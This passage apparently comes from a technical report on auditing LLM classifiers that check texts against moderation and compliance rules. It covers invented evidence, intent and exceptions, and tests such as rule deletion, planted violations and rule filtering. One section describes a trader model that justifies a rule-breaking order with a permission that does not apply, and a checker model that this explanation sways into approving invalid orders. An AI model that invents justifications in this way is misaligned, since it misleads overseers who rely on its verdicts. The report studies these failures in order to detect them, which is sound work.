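GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, but only 4.5% of those in which it had recognised mention. This is consistent with the confusion causing false violations, although an unclear reply could cause both errors. The models returned a single letter with no rationale, so Gligorić and colleagues could not see whether the models had misdescribed the replies.

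In a 2025 talk, Gligorić said that even the newest commercial models failed to separate counterspeech from the speech it opposes in at least 15% to 20% of cases (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered the rate substantially. Bernard does not name the models. The figure is close to GPT-4's rate for mistaking mention for use. GPT-4 flagged the reply about half as often, so operators should not take the figure as the share of counterspeech that a classifier would remove.

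Newer studies cover related problems. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models that blocked user requests for merely mentioning harmful procedures. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted communities use to express pride or friendship rather than to insult. Eight LLM-based systems judged 300 posts that community members had labelled, and they agreed poorly with the majority label (Cohen's κ between −0.10 and 0.30). The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use.

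Those results are weak evidence about the strongest current models, because the general-purpose models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The test also used WildGuard outside its main purpose, which is to judge conversations with chatbots. The annotators had to assume that each author belonged to the community in question, which may not be clear from the post alone.

This kind of error is easy to miss because the rationale may quote the offensive phrase word for word. The reviewer needs to read the whole sentence the phrase came from, because the quotation leaves out words that change its meaning, such as "the charge that" before the phrase or "is inaccurate" after it. A rationale that uses the policy's terms may still misapply them. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the rationales changed more than the decisions, and models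 repeated terms from the definition of reclaimed use even when explaining why a post was derogatory.

### Intent that the text does not state

Suppose a classifier finds that the savings advertisement breaks Rule A because "the advertiser wants readers to believe that the 5% will continue". Nothing in the advertisement states what the advertiser wants, so this is a suspicion, though it may be a reasonable one.

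In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a short scenario around each harmless comment and measured which topics became more prominent in the scenario. For comments that a model had wrongly flagged, the scenarios leaned systematically towards certain topics. This skew was stronger in more advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo, even though they made fewer false positives overall. Adding a topic cue before harmless comments also changed how often models flagged them, so the topic can influence a verdict. But the models wrote the scenarios on request, and they may not have imagined the same context when they judged the comments.

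A wrong label alone doesn't show that a classifier imagined intent. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a person who describes coming out to their parents as both hard and freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged the statement as unsafe, while Gemma 2 9B did not. The labels don't show whether the two models that flagged it imagined hostility, reacted to the topic or tend to flag too much in general.

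Imagined intent is likely to appear in a rationale as a phrase such as "aims to" or "is meant to", with no words from the text to support it. The reviewer should first check whether the rule concerns intent. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* includes a criterion based only on appearance, under which explicit or severe sensitive content is unsafe whether or not anyone meant harm. A rationale about motives is irrelevant to such a rule.

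When the rule does cover intent, some inference is unavoidable. In another of Hu's examples, OLMo 2 7B passed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which is hostile without using a slur. Calling it hostile requires an inference, but a reader can point to the words that support the inference.

### Related wording accepted as the required statement

Rule B requires a warning that capital is at risk. A lenient model might accept "Talk to an adviser before you invest" because both sentences urge caution. Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026), in *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, documented several substitutions of this kind. They gave GPT-5 the privacy policies of 91 shopping websites operating in Saudi Arabia and asked whether each policy declared four things covered by the country's data protection law:

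- how long the website keeps personal data
- a right to request its destruction
- a right to request a copy
- a way to file complaints

GPT-5 gave the same answer as the two researchers in 298 of 364 cases (82%). It was more lenient in 20 cases and stricter in 40. The researchers attributed two other disagreements to model errors and four to their own mistakes.

On the complaints question, GPT-5 accepted instructions for unsubscribing from marketing as a way to complain about data handling. It also accepted contact details in a page footer, which was outside the policy. In other cases it combined two facts, that the company uses data to respond to complaints and that it publishes general contact details, and concluded that the policy described a complaints procedure. Checking each fact separately would not expose this error, because the policy contains both facts and the model invented only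 the link between them.

Sometimes the text covers only part of what the rule requires. GPT-5 treated a right to delete an account as a general right to the destruction of personal data, and a retention period for comments as a retention period for all data. The sign of this error is a rationale that uses a broader term than the text, such as "data" instead of "comments".

Classifiers can easily make the same mistake with the statements that companies publish about modern slavery in their supply chains, because these statements are often vague and promotional. In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check sentences from these statements against nine criteria based on Australian law. One criterion requires direct approval by the company's principal governing body, such as its board, and vague terms don't count. The model was rewarded for correct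 labels and for rationales that a second LLM judged faithful to the rules.

The resulting model had an average F1 of 0.639, compared with 0.617 for GPT-4o with worked examples and 0.559 for the same small model trained without the second LLM's scores. Performance varied widely between criteria, with GPT-4o without examples scoring 0.855 on approval but 0.420 on descriptions of supply chains. F1 combines both kinds of error, so these scores do not measure how often vague wording led to false compliance.

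In one published error, the model altered a quotation from the sentence under review. The sentence reported approval "by the boards of the three reporting entities", but the model's rationale quoted it as "each of the reporting entities". The altered wording is closer to the rule, which allows a joint statement to qualify if each entity's board approves it. The model found compliance, but the dataset's label was non-compliance. That label is debatable because approval by all three boards seems to satisfy the rule, so the case is better evidence of an altered quotation than of a wrong verdict.

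A correct verdict can also rest on a detail that the text does not support. In another case, a company described how its staff respond to violations of its code, and the model wrote that this was remediation "for modern slavery cases". The published excerpt does not mention modern slavery, although the sentence came from a modern slavery statement. The second LLM scored this rationale 0.9 out of 1. A reviewer can catch such additions by marking which words in the rationale come from the rule and checking whether the text contains anything equivalent.

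Insisting on the rule's exact words creates the opposite problem. In 31 of the 40 cases where GPT-5 was stricter than Alashwali and Alhuzali, the policy offered a copy of personal data but did not promise it "in a readable and clear format", a phrase from the question. They had deliberately accepted such policies because the policies granted the essential right. GPT-5's answers were false violations only if a policy does not have to declare the format.

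### Exceptions that the rule does not contain

A model could pass an advertisement that promises 5% a year by claiming that Rule A "does not apply where readers are referred to an adviser", an exception that Rule A does not contain. In the closest documented cases, a model relaxed a requirement, misapplied a permission, or let a real exception affect how it judged texts that the exception did not cover.

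Alashwali and Alhuzali found that GPT-5 sometimes seemed to apply European law instead of Saudi law. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a right of access includes a right to a copy of the data, but Saudi law treats these as separate rights. In six cases, GPT-5 accepted a right to access or transfer data as a right to a copy. The policies did contain the rights it cited, so checking quotations from them would not reveal the error. A reviewer would have to notice that the rationale relied on a definition from a different law.

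In ReguSim, DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as a trader, used a permission in one rule to justify breaking another. The rules barred trades at prices more than 10% away from the previous close. The model noted that the price had risen 15.4% but still ordered a sale of 900 shares, explaining that "selling existing long shares is permitted" under the rule on reselling recently bought shares. That permission does not override the price limit. The model was justifying its own order, not classifying someone else's, but a classifier could make the same mistake.

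Luo and colleagues also tested whether such explanations sway a model that checks the orders. They gave four models 128 orders that the simulated market had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 when given only the rules, the account data and the order, and 19 when also given the trader's explanation, even though the prompt included a warning that the explanation was not authoritative. It accepted 2 when the prompt also included an instruction to check each claim against the account data. The other three models showed no clear change.

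Almost all of Claude Fable's errors involved orders that exceeded the trader's cash or holdings. None of the four models accepted an order that broke the price limit or the resale rule, so the trader's explanation seems to have led Claude Fable to overlook the account figures rather than to accept an exception to a rule.

A real exception can also make a classifier less likely to flag texts that the exception does not cover. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the hate speech policy of Google's ShieldGemma stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Although F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, ShieldGemma did not get better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses. F1 rose mainly because ShieldGemma had been flagging too much before the change.

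When a rationale uses words such as "permitted", "exempt" or "does not apply", the reviewer should check whether the rule contains the exception. If it doesn't, the model has invented the exception. Otherwise, the reviewer still needs to check that the text meets the exception's conditions.

### Clauses that the document lacks

The longer the document, the more plausible it is that a required clause appears somewhere in it. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) describes an assistant for answering questions about privacy policies that told a user, "Yes, PayPal undergoes external audits and reviews", and added that these ensured compliance with the company's policies on anonymising data. The policy did not specify any such audits. If the assistant had been a classifier checking a rule that required external audits, the same statement would have produced a false compliance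 verdict.

GPT-5 made a related mistake with a policy that consisted only of headings. It gave partial credit for declarations about retention, destruction and copies because words in the headings matched the questions. Tables of contents could cause the same error in long contracts.

The sign of an invented clause is a claim that it exists without saying where. A reviewer can ask for the section and the wording, then check that the passage is a full provision and not just a heading. Failing to find the clause on a quick read is weak evidence that the model invented it. Alashwali and Alhuzali overlooked one declaration in a 5,930-word policy and another in a policy divided into 26 collapsible menus, and GPT-5's answers revealed both mistakes.

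The reviewer should also confirm that the model received the same text the reviewer is reading, because a mismatch can make an accurate rationale look invented. One website's policy appeared blank in a browser but had text in the page's code. Other policies were in pop-up windows or PDF files that the researchers' extraction tool could not read.

### Whether models lean one way

Some models do have a consistent lean, but they lean in different directions. Hu, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, combined seven safety benchmarks into one test with about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful. Each model had to flag an item or leave it alone:

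| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Repeating the test on five of the models with different random seeds barely changed their error rates, and leaving out any one benchmark did not change the ranking by direction of error. Rewording the policy left the direction of error unchanged in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo. Part of those two models' bias toward one type of error therefore comes from favouring one answer position regardless of content.

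Training can also change which error a classifier is more prone to. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason before answering flagged 16.5% of harmless items, down from 84.8%, but missed 20.8% of harmful ones, up from 7.7%.

Hu also tested four guard models on six of the benchmarks. All four flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the general-purpose models, which flagged 32.9% of them on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses probably come from that narrow policy rather than from misreading the text. A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a severe weakness. WildGuard, one of the four guard models, raised few false alarms in Hu's test but flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's.

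The better direction to lean depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error. Hu expresses the expected cost per text as:

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

Here π is the base rate of harmful texts, FA is the share of harmless texts flagged, Miss is the share of harmful texts missed, and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. If 1% of texts are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo has the lowest cost of the six general-purpose open models, at about 0.15. But a program that flagged nothing would have a cost of only 0.10. When violations are rare, a model can have a low cost just because it flags few texts.

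Hu recorded decisions and confidence scores but not rationales, so the causes of these leanings are unknown. Llama 3.1 8B might invent evidence against harmless texts, or it might read them accurately and apply too strict a standard. The benchmarks also test only for forbidden content, so they cannot show how the same models would handle requirements.

On requirements, 40 of GPT-5's answers about privacy policies were stricter than the researchers' and 20 were more lenient. Most of the stricter answers came from the question about a readable copy. On the other three questions, 9 were stricter and 13 were more lenient, so the apparent lean towards strictness is due more to one phrase in the readable-copy question than to a general tendency of the model.

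## Measuring how much of the error comes from invented evidence

An invented quotation next to a wrong verdict does not prove that the invention caused the error, since the model may have written it to fit a verdict it had already reached. To estimate how much of the error comes from invented evidence, an operator can take four steps in order:

1. Draw a random sample of verdicts, from cleared texts as well as flagged ones.
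2. Label each verdict as right or wrong, and separately label its evidence as supported or invented.
3. Change the rule or the text and see whether the verdict changes too.
4. Report each rate with an interval that reflects the size of the sample.

Published studies mostly cover the third step, often with classifiers that give no rationale.

### Sampling a stream of verdicts

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 advertisements against Rule A, and 200 of them promise future returns. It catches 180 of these and also flags 490 advertisements that comply.

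| | Breaks Rule A | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is only about 27% (180 of 670), even though the classifier wrongly flags just 5% of the compliant advertisements.

False violations are easy to find in this stream, since a random sample of 100 flagged advertisements would contain about 73. The 20 missed violations are much harder to find among 9,330 cleared advertisements. A random check of 500 would turn up about one on average, and about a third of such checks would find none. If an auditor found exactly one, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 105 missed violations in the whole stream, so recall could be anywhere from 63% to 98%.

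Advertisers' complaints mostly reveal false violations, because an advertiser may appeal a false violation verdict but has no reason to report a violation that the classifier missed. A log of known errors will therefore contain many inventions that produced false violations, such as a promise that the advertisement doesn't contain, but few that produced false compliance, such as an exception that isn't in Rule A.

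Planted violations help correct for this undercount. The operator takes compliant advertisements, changes "has paid 5%" to "will pay 5%", and mixes 200 altered versions into the stream. If the classifier misses 20 of them, the miss rate is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 15%. The classifier caught 180 real violations, so that interval implies it missed between 13 and 32, a far narrower range than the random check gave. The estimate is reliable only if the planted violations are as hard to spot as the real ones.

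### Texts with a known answer

Known-clean texts serve the same purpose for false violations. The operator builds or selects texts that certainly comply, so any violation verdict is wrong, and the evidence cited for it must be invented or misjudged.

In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built texts of this kind by writing four versions of each of 270 Chinese criminal cases: the full facts, a shorter version that kept everything essential, a version without the decisive facts, and a bare accusation. They then asked two small models whether the facts established a given charge. The facts in the last two versions did not, but Qwen3-8B still found the charge established 85% of the time in one set of cases and 63% in another. GLM-4-9B did so 84% of the time in the second set. Both models rejected fewer than 4% of the charges that the facts did support.

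The short but sufficient version is a useful control because a model that treats every brief text as lacking evidence will fail it. The models were base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and they gave no reasons for their verdicts. The figures therefore show how often the models gave false violation verdicts, not how often they invented evidence.

A classifier can also learn how the test texts were made. In the same study, training Qwen3-8B on pairs of cases that differed in one decisive fact raised its F1 on new pairs of the same kind from 0.71 to 0.99. But on the versions with insufficient evidence, the trained model wrongly found the charge established 94% and 97% of the time. An operator who makes training texts and planted texts the same way could get a similarly inflated score.

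A correct verdict can also lack support. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test in which two models judged 300 claims with the relevant evidence replaced by material written for other claims. The 9-billion-parameter model still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 21. Of these verdicts, 27 and 17 respectively were correct, perhaps because the models had learned the facts in training. An accuracy score would count them as successes, although the supplied evidence did not support them. A known-answer test should therefore score whether the supplied text supports the verdict as well as whether the verdict is correct.

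### Labelling the verdict and the evidence separately

One reviewer should decide whether the advertisement complies with the rule without seeing the model's rationale, which might sway the decision. Another should check each factual statement in the rationale against its source without knowing whether the verdict was right, because reviewers who know that a verdict is wrong are likely to look harder for something invented.

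The verdict also needs a third label, "disputed". When Majumdar and colleagues judged difficult moderation decisions, their agreement with one another was only fair, and labeling such cases "right" or "wrong" would make differences of judgment look like errors. An LLM can label evidence more cheaply than people can, but humans should check a sample of its labels because it can miss invented details, as the second LLM did in Xu and colleagues' study.

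The audit should include correct verdicts too. Suppose reviewers find invented evidence in 30 of 100 false violations. If they also find it in 28 of 100 correct violation verdicts, the model invents evidence about as often when it is right, so invention probably explains little of the error. If they find it in only 3 of 100 correct violation verdicts, invention is much more likely to be a cause. But a text that is hard to read could cause both the invention and the wrong verdict, so the next step is to change the rule or the text directly.

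### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

A verdict that rests on the supplied rule should sometimes change when the rule does. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this in October 2026 with five models and 20 domains, including data protection, finance, AI safety and platform policies. They sampled about 200 cases per domain from OmniCompliance-100K, a dataset whose labels come from records of regulatory enforcement. Each model first judged a case under its original rule. It then judged the same case under altered versions of the rule:

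- **Delete:** the rule is blank.
- **Swap:** a rule from a different domain takes its place.
- **Negate:** "must" and "shall" become "must not" and "shall not". Rules without either word are left out of this condition.

The measure is called Output Compliance Sensitivity (OCS). For a model M, a document d, a rule R and its altered version R_τ, it compares the two verdicts V:

OCS_τ = 1 if V(M, d, R) ≠ V(M, d, R_τ), and 0 otherwise

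The average over all cases is the share of verdicts that changed. It was low for every model:

| Model | Changed: delete | Changed: swap | Changed: negate | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
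| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The four general-purpose models were correct about 90% of the time, and deleting the rule lowered their accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published figures imply that deletion made 132 correct verdicts wrong and about 120 wrong verdicts correct.

A low rate of changed verdicts has to be compared with the rate expected by chance, because a model that gives the same answer to everything will never change its verdict. If p is the share of "compliant" verdicts under the original rule and q the share under the altered one, two unrelated verdicts would differ at a rate of p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For the general-purpose models this rate is between 48% and 50%, far above the 7% to 9% that Sadhu and colleagues observed across the three conditions. Llama Guard's verdict was "compliant" in more than 98% of cases,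 so its expected rate was only 1.9%, and the observed rate was 1.3%. Its developers trained it on 14 fixed safety categories, and the researchers had put each rule in a slot meant for those categories. Its 51% accuracy therefore reflects a poor fit to the task and is little evidence about guard models trained to read rules.

The general-purpose models may have needed the rule so rarely because the case descriptions gave away the answer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit from the same company, supports this explanation. The audit used the same dataset but removed the stated outcome of each case. A simple word-counting model still separated violations from compliant cases with an AUC of 0.90 when it had the rule and 0.93 when it did not. Descriptions of cases that end badly for a company also tend to sound negative whatever the rule,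 and a measure of positive and negative sentiment fitted to film reviews reached an AUC of 0.91.

*Verdict Without the Rule* separately examines harder cases, in which a model's verdict was correct with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 such cases, and Llama Guard had 49. Swapping the rule changed the verdict in 73% to 100% of them, so the models did respond to the rule when their verdict would have been wrong without it.

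That result is weaker than it looks, because removing the rule had already changed the verdict in every case in this subset, so swapping the rules was likely to change it too. Given how often each model answered "compliant" under the swapped rules, chance alone would have changed the verdict in 67% to 72% of the general-purpose models' cases. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded its chance rate, with 78% against 67%, while Llama Guard's 100% was equal to its chance rate.

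### Attempts to make models use the rule

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to make the models rely more on the rule. One prompt told the model to copy the most relevant clause before giving its verdict. On cases where Llama 3.3 70B had never changed its verdict, this prompt did not significantly improve any of the five models, and it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The new prompt also contained the full rule, whereas the original cut it off after 300 characters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Asking a model to quote a rule may make its rationale easier to check, but this experiment provides no evidence that it improves verdicts.

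In each general-purpose model, the researchers then found a direction in the activations that separates compliant cases from violations, much as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no" answers. Altering the rule shifted the activations along this direction by only 13% to 23% of their usual score. In the two Llama models, the researchers also pushed the activations towards "compliant" or "non-compliant" during the answer, at two strengths each. No setting significantly raised accuracy. Pushing Llama 3.3 70B towards "non-compliant" lowered its accuracy on the most rule-sensitive cases from 79.2% to 73.3%, but this was one of 16 comparisons, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The rule may also affect activations in ways that this single direction does not capture.

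The study's main figures have several limits. All five models are older open models, well behind the current frontier. The standard prompt cut rules off after 300 characters, so it may sometimes have left out the decisive clause. An unchanged verdict also does not prove that the model ignored the rule. The model may have applied the rule and reached the same answer that common sense would give, or, with the rule deleted, it may have recalled a well-known law such as the EU's data protection regulation.

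Sensitivity also varied with the data. Llama 3.3 70B changed 8.1% of its verdicts on OmniCompliance, 25.5% on the legal benchmark LegalBench and 31.8% on ContractNLI, a set of confidentiality agreements. Its accuracy on LegalBench was no better than chance, so some of those changes may have been unstable guesses. It was right 78.6% of the time on ContractNLI, which makes the higher sensitivity there more convincing. An operator should therefore run the test on the texts and rules that the classifier will be used with.

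### Rule changes that should reverse the verdict

When the rule is missing, there is no correct verdict to compare with. A stronger test changes the rule so that the correct verdict changes too. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* includes a controlled version of this test.

In one example, a rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A second rule swaps the two limits. One scenario describes a retail account holding $2,500, and another describes an institutional account holding the same amount. Under the first rule, the retail account is over the limit and the institutional one is not. Under the second rule, the reverse is true. A classifier that reads only the rule or only the scenario cannot do better than chance.

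The researchers wrote 200 such groups of four cases. Guessing would get all four right in about 6% of groups. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and the guard model presented in *LPG* got all four right in at most 1% of groups, as did Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer in a single token. When the same Llama model reasoned step by step, it got all four right in 74% of a sample of 40 groups, with an interval of 59% to 85%. The test was small and used one prompt, but it shows that even an older 8-billion-parameter model can apply a supplied rule if it can reason through the case before answering. Copying out a clause, as in *Verdict Without the Rule*, may not let the model do that reasoning.

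A simpler version removes only the rule that a text breaks, so the correct verdict becomes compliance. In *LPG*, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of such cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to read policies, did so in only 36%.

The guard model from *LPG* did little better when Sadhu and colleagues tested it in the same way. Of 182 violations it had flagged, it cleared 44.5% after they removed the violated rule, and only 7.1% when they replaced that rule with one that permitted the conduct. Yet the model cited the correct rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time, so a reviewer who checked only the citations would have found almost nothing wrong.

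These tests need a control because verdicts can change even when the meaning of the prompt doesn't. Reordering the list of rules changed about 7.5% of the LPG model's verdicts, so the permissive rule had no larger effect than reordering did. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) used rewording as their control. They gave models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether there was a breach of Article 8, on private life, or of Article 3, on torture. Switching the article changed 31% to 59% of verdicts, depending on the model, while rewording the question changed 14% to 23%.

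The right answer can be the same under both articles, so not every verdict in that test should have changed. In a similar test on confidentiality agreements, Sadhu and colleagues separated out the cases where the right answer differed. The models changed their verdicts in only 50% to 67% of these. But each model had just 12 such cases, so one case moves the rate by about eight percentage points.

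### Changing the text

The matching test on the text removes the passage that the rationale cites. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that point to the evidence for their answers, defines two measures of this kind:

Comprehensiveness = P(verdict | full text) − P(verdict | text without the cited passages)

Sufficiency = P(verdict | full text) − P(verdict | cited passages alone)

If the verdict rests on the cited passages, removing them should lower the model's confidence a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies both measures to outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. An operator who can see only verdicts can count how many change under each test.

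Suppose the classifier finds that the savings advertisement violates Rule A and cites "has paid 5% a year since 2019". Removing that sentence leaves only "Talk to an adviser before you invest." If the classifier still finds a violation in the shortened advertisement, the original verdict did not depend on the cited sentence alone. If the verdict changes to compliance, it did depend on that sentence, and the model's misreading of the sentence as a promise is a likely cause of the error.

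When a rule requires a statement, the operator tests a violation verdict by adding the statement, since a missing one cannot be deleted. For Rule B, the operator adds "Your capital is at risk" and checks that the verdict changes to compliance. To test a false compliance verdict that cites "Talk to an adviser" as the warning, the operator deletes that sentence. If the verdict changes to violation, the model was counting the advice as a risk warning. In both cases, the operator also adds or deletes an irrelevant sentence of similar length to measure how often verdicts change when they should not.

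*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a test of this kind on systems that match patients to clinical trials. When a system rejected a patient, an LLM edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and the system judged the patient again. Only 27% to 65% of rejections became acceptances, depending on the system. The rate was 59.5% for a GPT-5 system that reasoned through the criteria.

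A clinician who checked a sample of the edits found about 80% of them valid. If that share held for every system, and no faulty edit had changed a verdict, the best system's rate would rise from 65% to about 81%. Some patients may also have had a second disqualifying condition that the system had noticed but not mentioned. An unchanged verdict therefore shows that the stated reasons were incomplete, but not that they were false. The test also covered only the reasons given for rejecting patients, not those given for wrongly accepting them.

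A similar check can be built into the classifier. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of alerts about possible money laundering, tested whether a system's explanations changed appropriately when key evidence was removed. A system that only retrieved relevant evidence scored 0.57, while the full system, which also tested its explanations against altered cases, scored 0.76.

None of these edits works on a wholly invented quotation, because there is no passage to remove. The operator can instead run the classifier on the same advertisement ten times. If it finds a violation in the three runs that invent a promise and compliance in the seven that don't, the invention and the error are clearly correlated. This is weaker evidence than an edit, since a temporary tendency towards a violation verdict could cause both the invention and the error. Inventions about the rule are easier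 to test. If the model claims that Rule A bans any mention of past returns, the operator can add "Advertisements may report past returns" to the rule and see whether the violation verdict disappears.

### Reporting the result

Suppose the auditors find invented evidence in 30 of 100 false violations. The 95% interval for the true share, by a standard method called the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

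Here p is 0.30, n is 100 and z is 1.96, so the interval is about 22% to 40%. In the stream of 10,000 advertisements, between 107 and 194 of the 490 false violations would then involve invented evidence. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. For example, finding invented evidence in 120 of 400 false violations would give 26% to 35%.

A report should give the share of errors that contain an invention separately from the share that depend on one. If the verdict changed in the follow-up tests for only 18 of the 30 cases, the second figure is 18%, with an interval of about 12% to 27%. This figure is the better estimate of how much error an operator could remove by stopping the inventions. The interval reflects only chance in which errors were sampled. Mislabelled cases and faulty edits add uncertainty that a larger sample will not reduce.

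Rates should also be separate for each rule. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company estimates the number of posts it wrongly removes from Facebook and Instagram. It measures precision for each type of harm, combines this with the number of removals of that type, and adds up the results:

Wrongful removals = Σₕ Nₕ · (1 − precisionₕ)

Nₕ is the number of removals for harm type h. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so a single precision figure would mostly describe spam. When a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category. The estimate includes mistakes by human reviewers and leaves out violations that nobody removed. An operator could extend the method by multiplying each category's wrongful removals by the share that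 an audit traces to invented evidence.

A small audit can miss a real improvement between two versions of a classifier. If a new prompt lowers inventions from 30 in 100 false violations to 20 in a different 100, the interval for the improvement runs from −2 to 22 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. Running both versions on the same 100 texts is more informative. Suppose the totals are again 30 and 20, because the new prompt removes 14 inventions and introduces 4. McNemar's test counts only the texts on which the two versions differ. If the prompts were equally good, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would be about 3%.

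## Selecting and structuring the rules before the model judges

A long policy gives a model more rules to misapply and more wording to mistake for the text under review. Structured rule filtering is meant to reduce both risks. The operator splits the policy into single rules, selects those that could apply to the text, asks the model about each one separately, and combines the answers in code. Research on these steps and on two alternatives mostly shows more accurate verdicts. None of the studies counted invented statements with and without the method, so it plausibly reduces invented evidence, but this is unproven.

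### How rule filtering works

Suppose a policy states, "Investment advertisements must not promise future returns and must warn that capital is at risk." An advertisement can meet one requirement and break the other, so the operator splits them into Rule A and Rule B.

For each rule, the operator records which texts it covers, when it applies, what it demands and what it exempts. The table adds a made-up Rule C about loans:

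| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Investment advertisements | Investment advertisements | Loan advertisements |
| **Condition** | Mentions returns | None | None |
| **Demand** | No promise of future returns | A warning that capital is at risk | The annual interest rate |
| **Exceptions** | None | None | None |

Writing "none" under exceptions helps reviewers catch exceptions the model invents. If the model later claims that Rule B exempts advertisements that send readers to an adviser, a reviewer can see that the record lists no exceptions and reject the claim.

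The filter then selects the rules that could apply. The savings advertisement offers an investment, so the filter keeps Rules A and B and drops Rule C. A filter can use known facts about the text, such as the product type the advertiser declared, or it can use keywords, a similarity search or another model call. Similarity search is risky for requirements because an advertisement that breaks Rule B may not mention risk at all, so a search for rules that resemble the advertisement could miss Rule B. Selecting requirements by document type avoids this problem.

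Next, the model answers one factual question per rule: "Does the advertisement promise future returns?" and "Does the advertisement warn that capital is at risk?" It must quote the relevant words for every "yes". For the savings advertisement, both correct answers are "no". Code converts the answers into verdicts:

Violation of Rule A = promise present

Violation of Rule B = warning absent

The code returns compliance with Rule A and a violation of Rule B, and the advertisement fails overall because it breaks at least one rule. The model doesn't have to determine that the same "no" means compliance under one rule and violation under the other. The model can still get the facts wrong, for instance by classifying "Talk to an adviser" as a risk warning, so someone has to check the extracted facts against the text.

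### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose that for any given rule, the model wrongly finds a violation in 1% of compliant texts, and that its errors on different rules are independent. With n rules, the chance that a compliant text receives at least one false violation is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

For 100 rules this comes to 63%, so about 6,200 of 9,800 compliant advertisements would receive at least one false violation. For 8 rules it comes to 8%, or about 760 advertisements. Without a filter, keeping the share at 5% with 100 rules would require an error rate of about 0.05% per rule.

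The filter can also drop the relevant rule. If it does so for 3% of violations, recall cannot exceed 97%, however good the model is. These losses are hard to notice because the model writes no rationale for a rule it never judges. Planted violations can expose them. If the filter keeps the right rule for all of 100 randomly chosen planted violations, the operator can be about 95% confident that it drops the relevant rule for fewer than 3% of violations of that kind.

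Errors on different rules are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads "has paid 5%" as "promises 5%" may report violations of separate rules on promises, guarantees and misleading claims. When errors cluster on the same texts, fewer texts are affected. If the 100 rules formed 20 groups of five, and the errors within each group always coincided, only 18% of compliant texts would receive a false violation. If the model misjudged all 100 rules on the same 1% of texts, cutting the list to eight would not reduce the number of texts affected.

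The error rate also varies between rules, which weakens the case for filtering, because a filter keeps the rules closest to the text and the model probably misapplies those most often. Suppose the 8 rules that the filter keeps each have a 7% error rate and the other 92 each have a 0.5% rate. The average is still about 1%, but filtering now lowers the share of compliant texts with a false violation only from 65% to 44%, compared with 63% to 8% when every rule has a 1% error rate.

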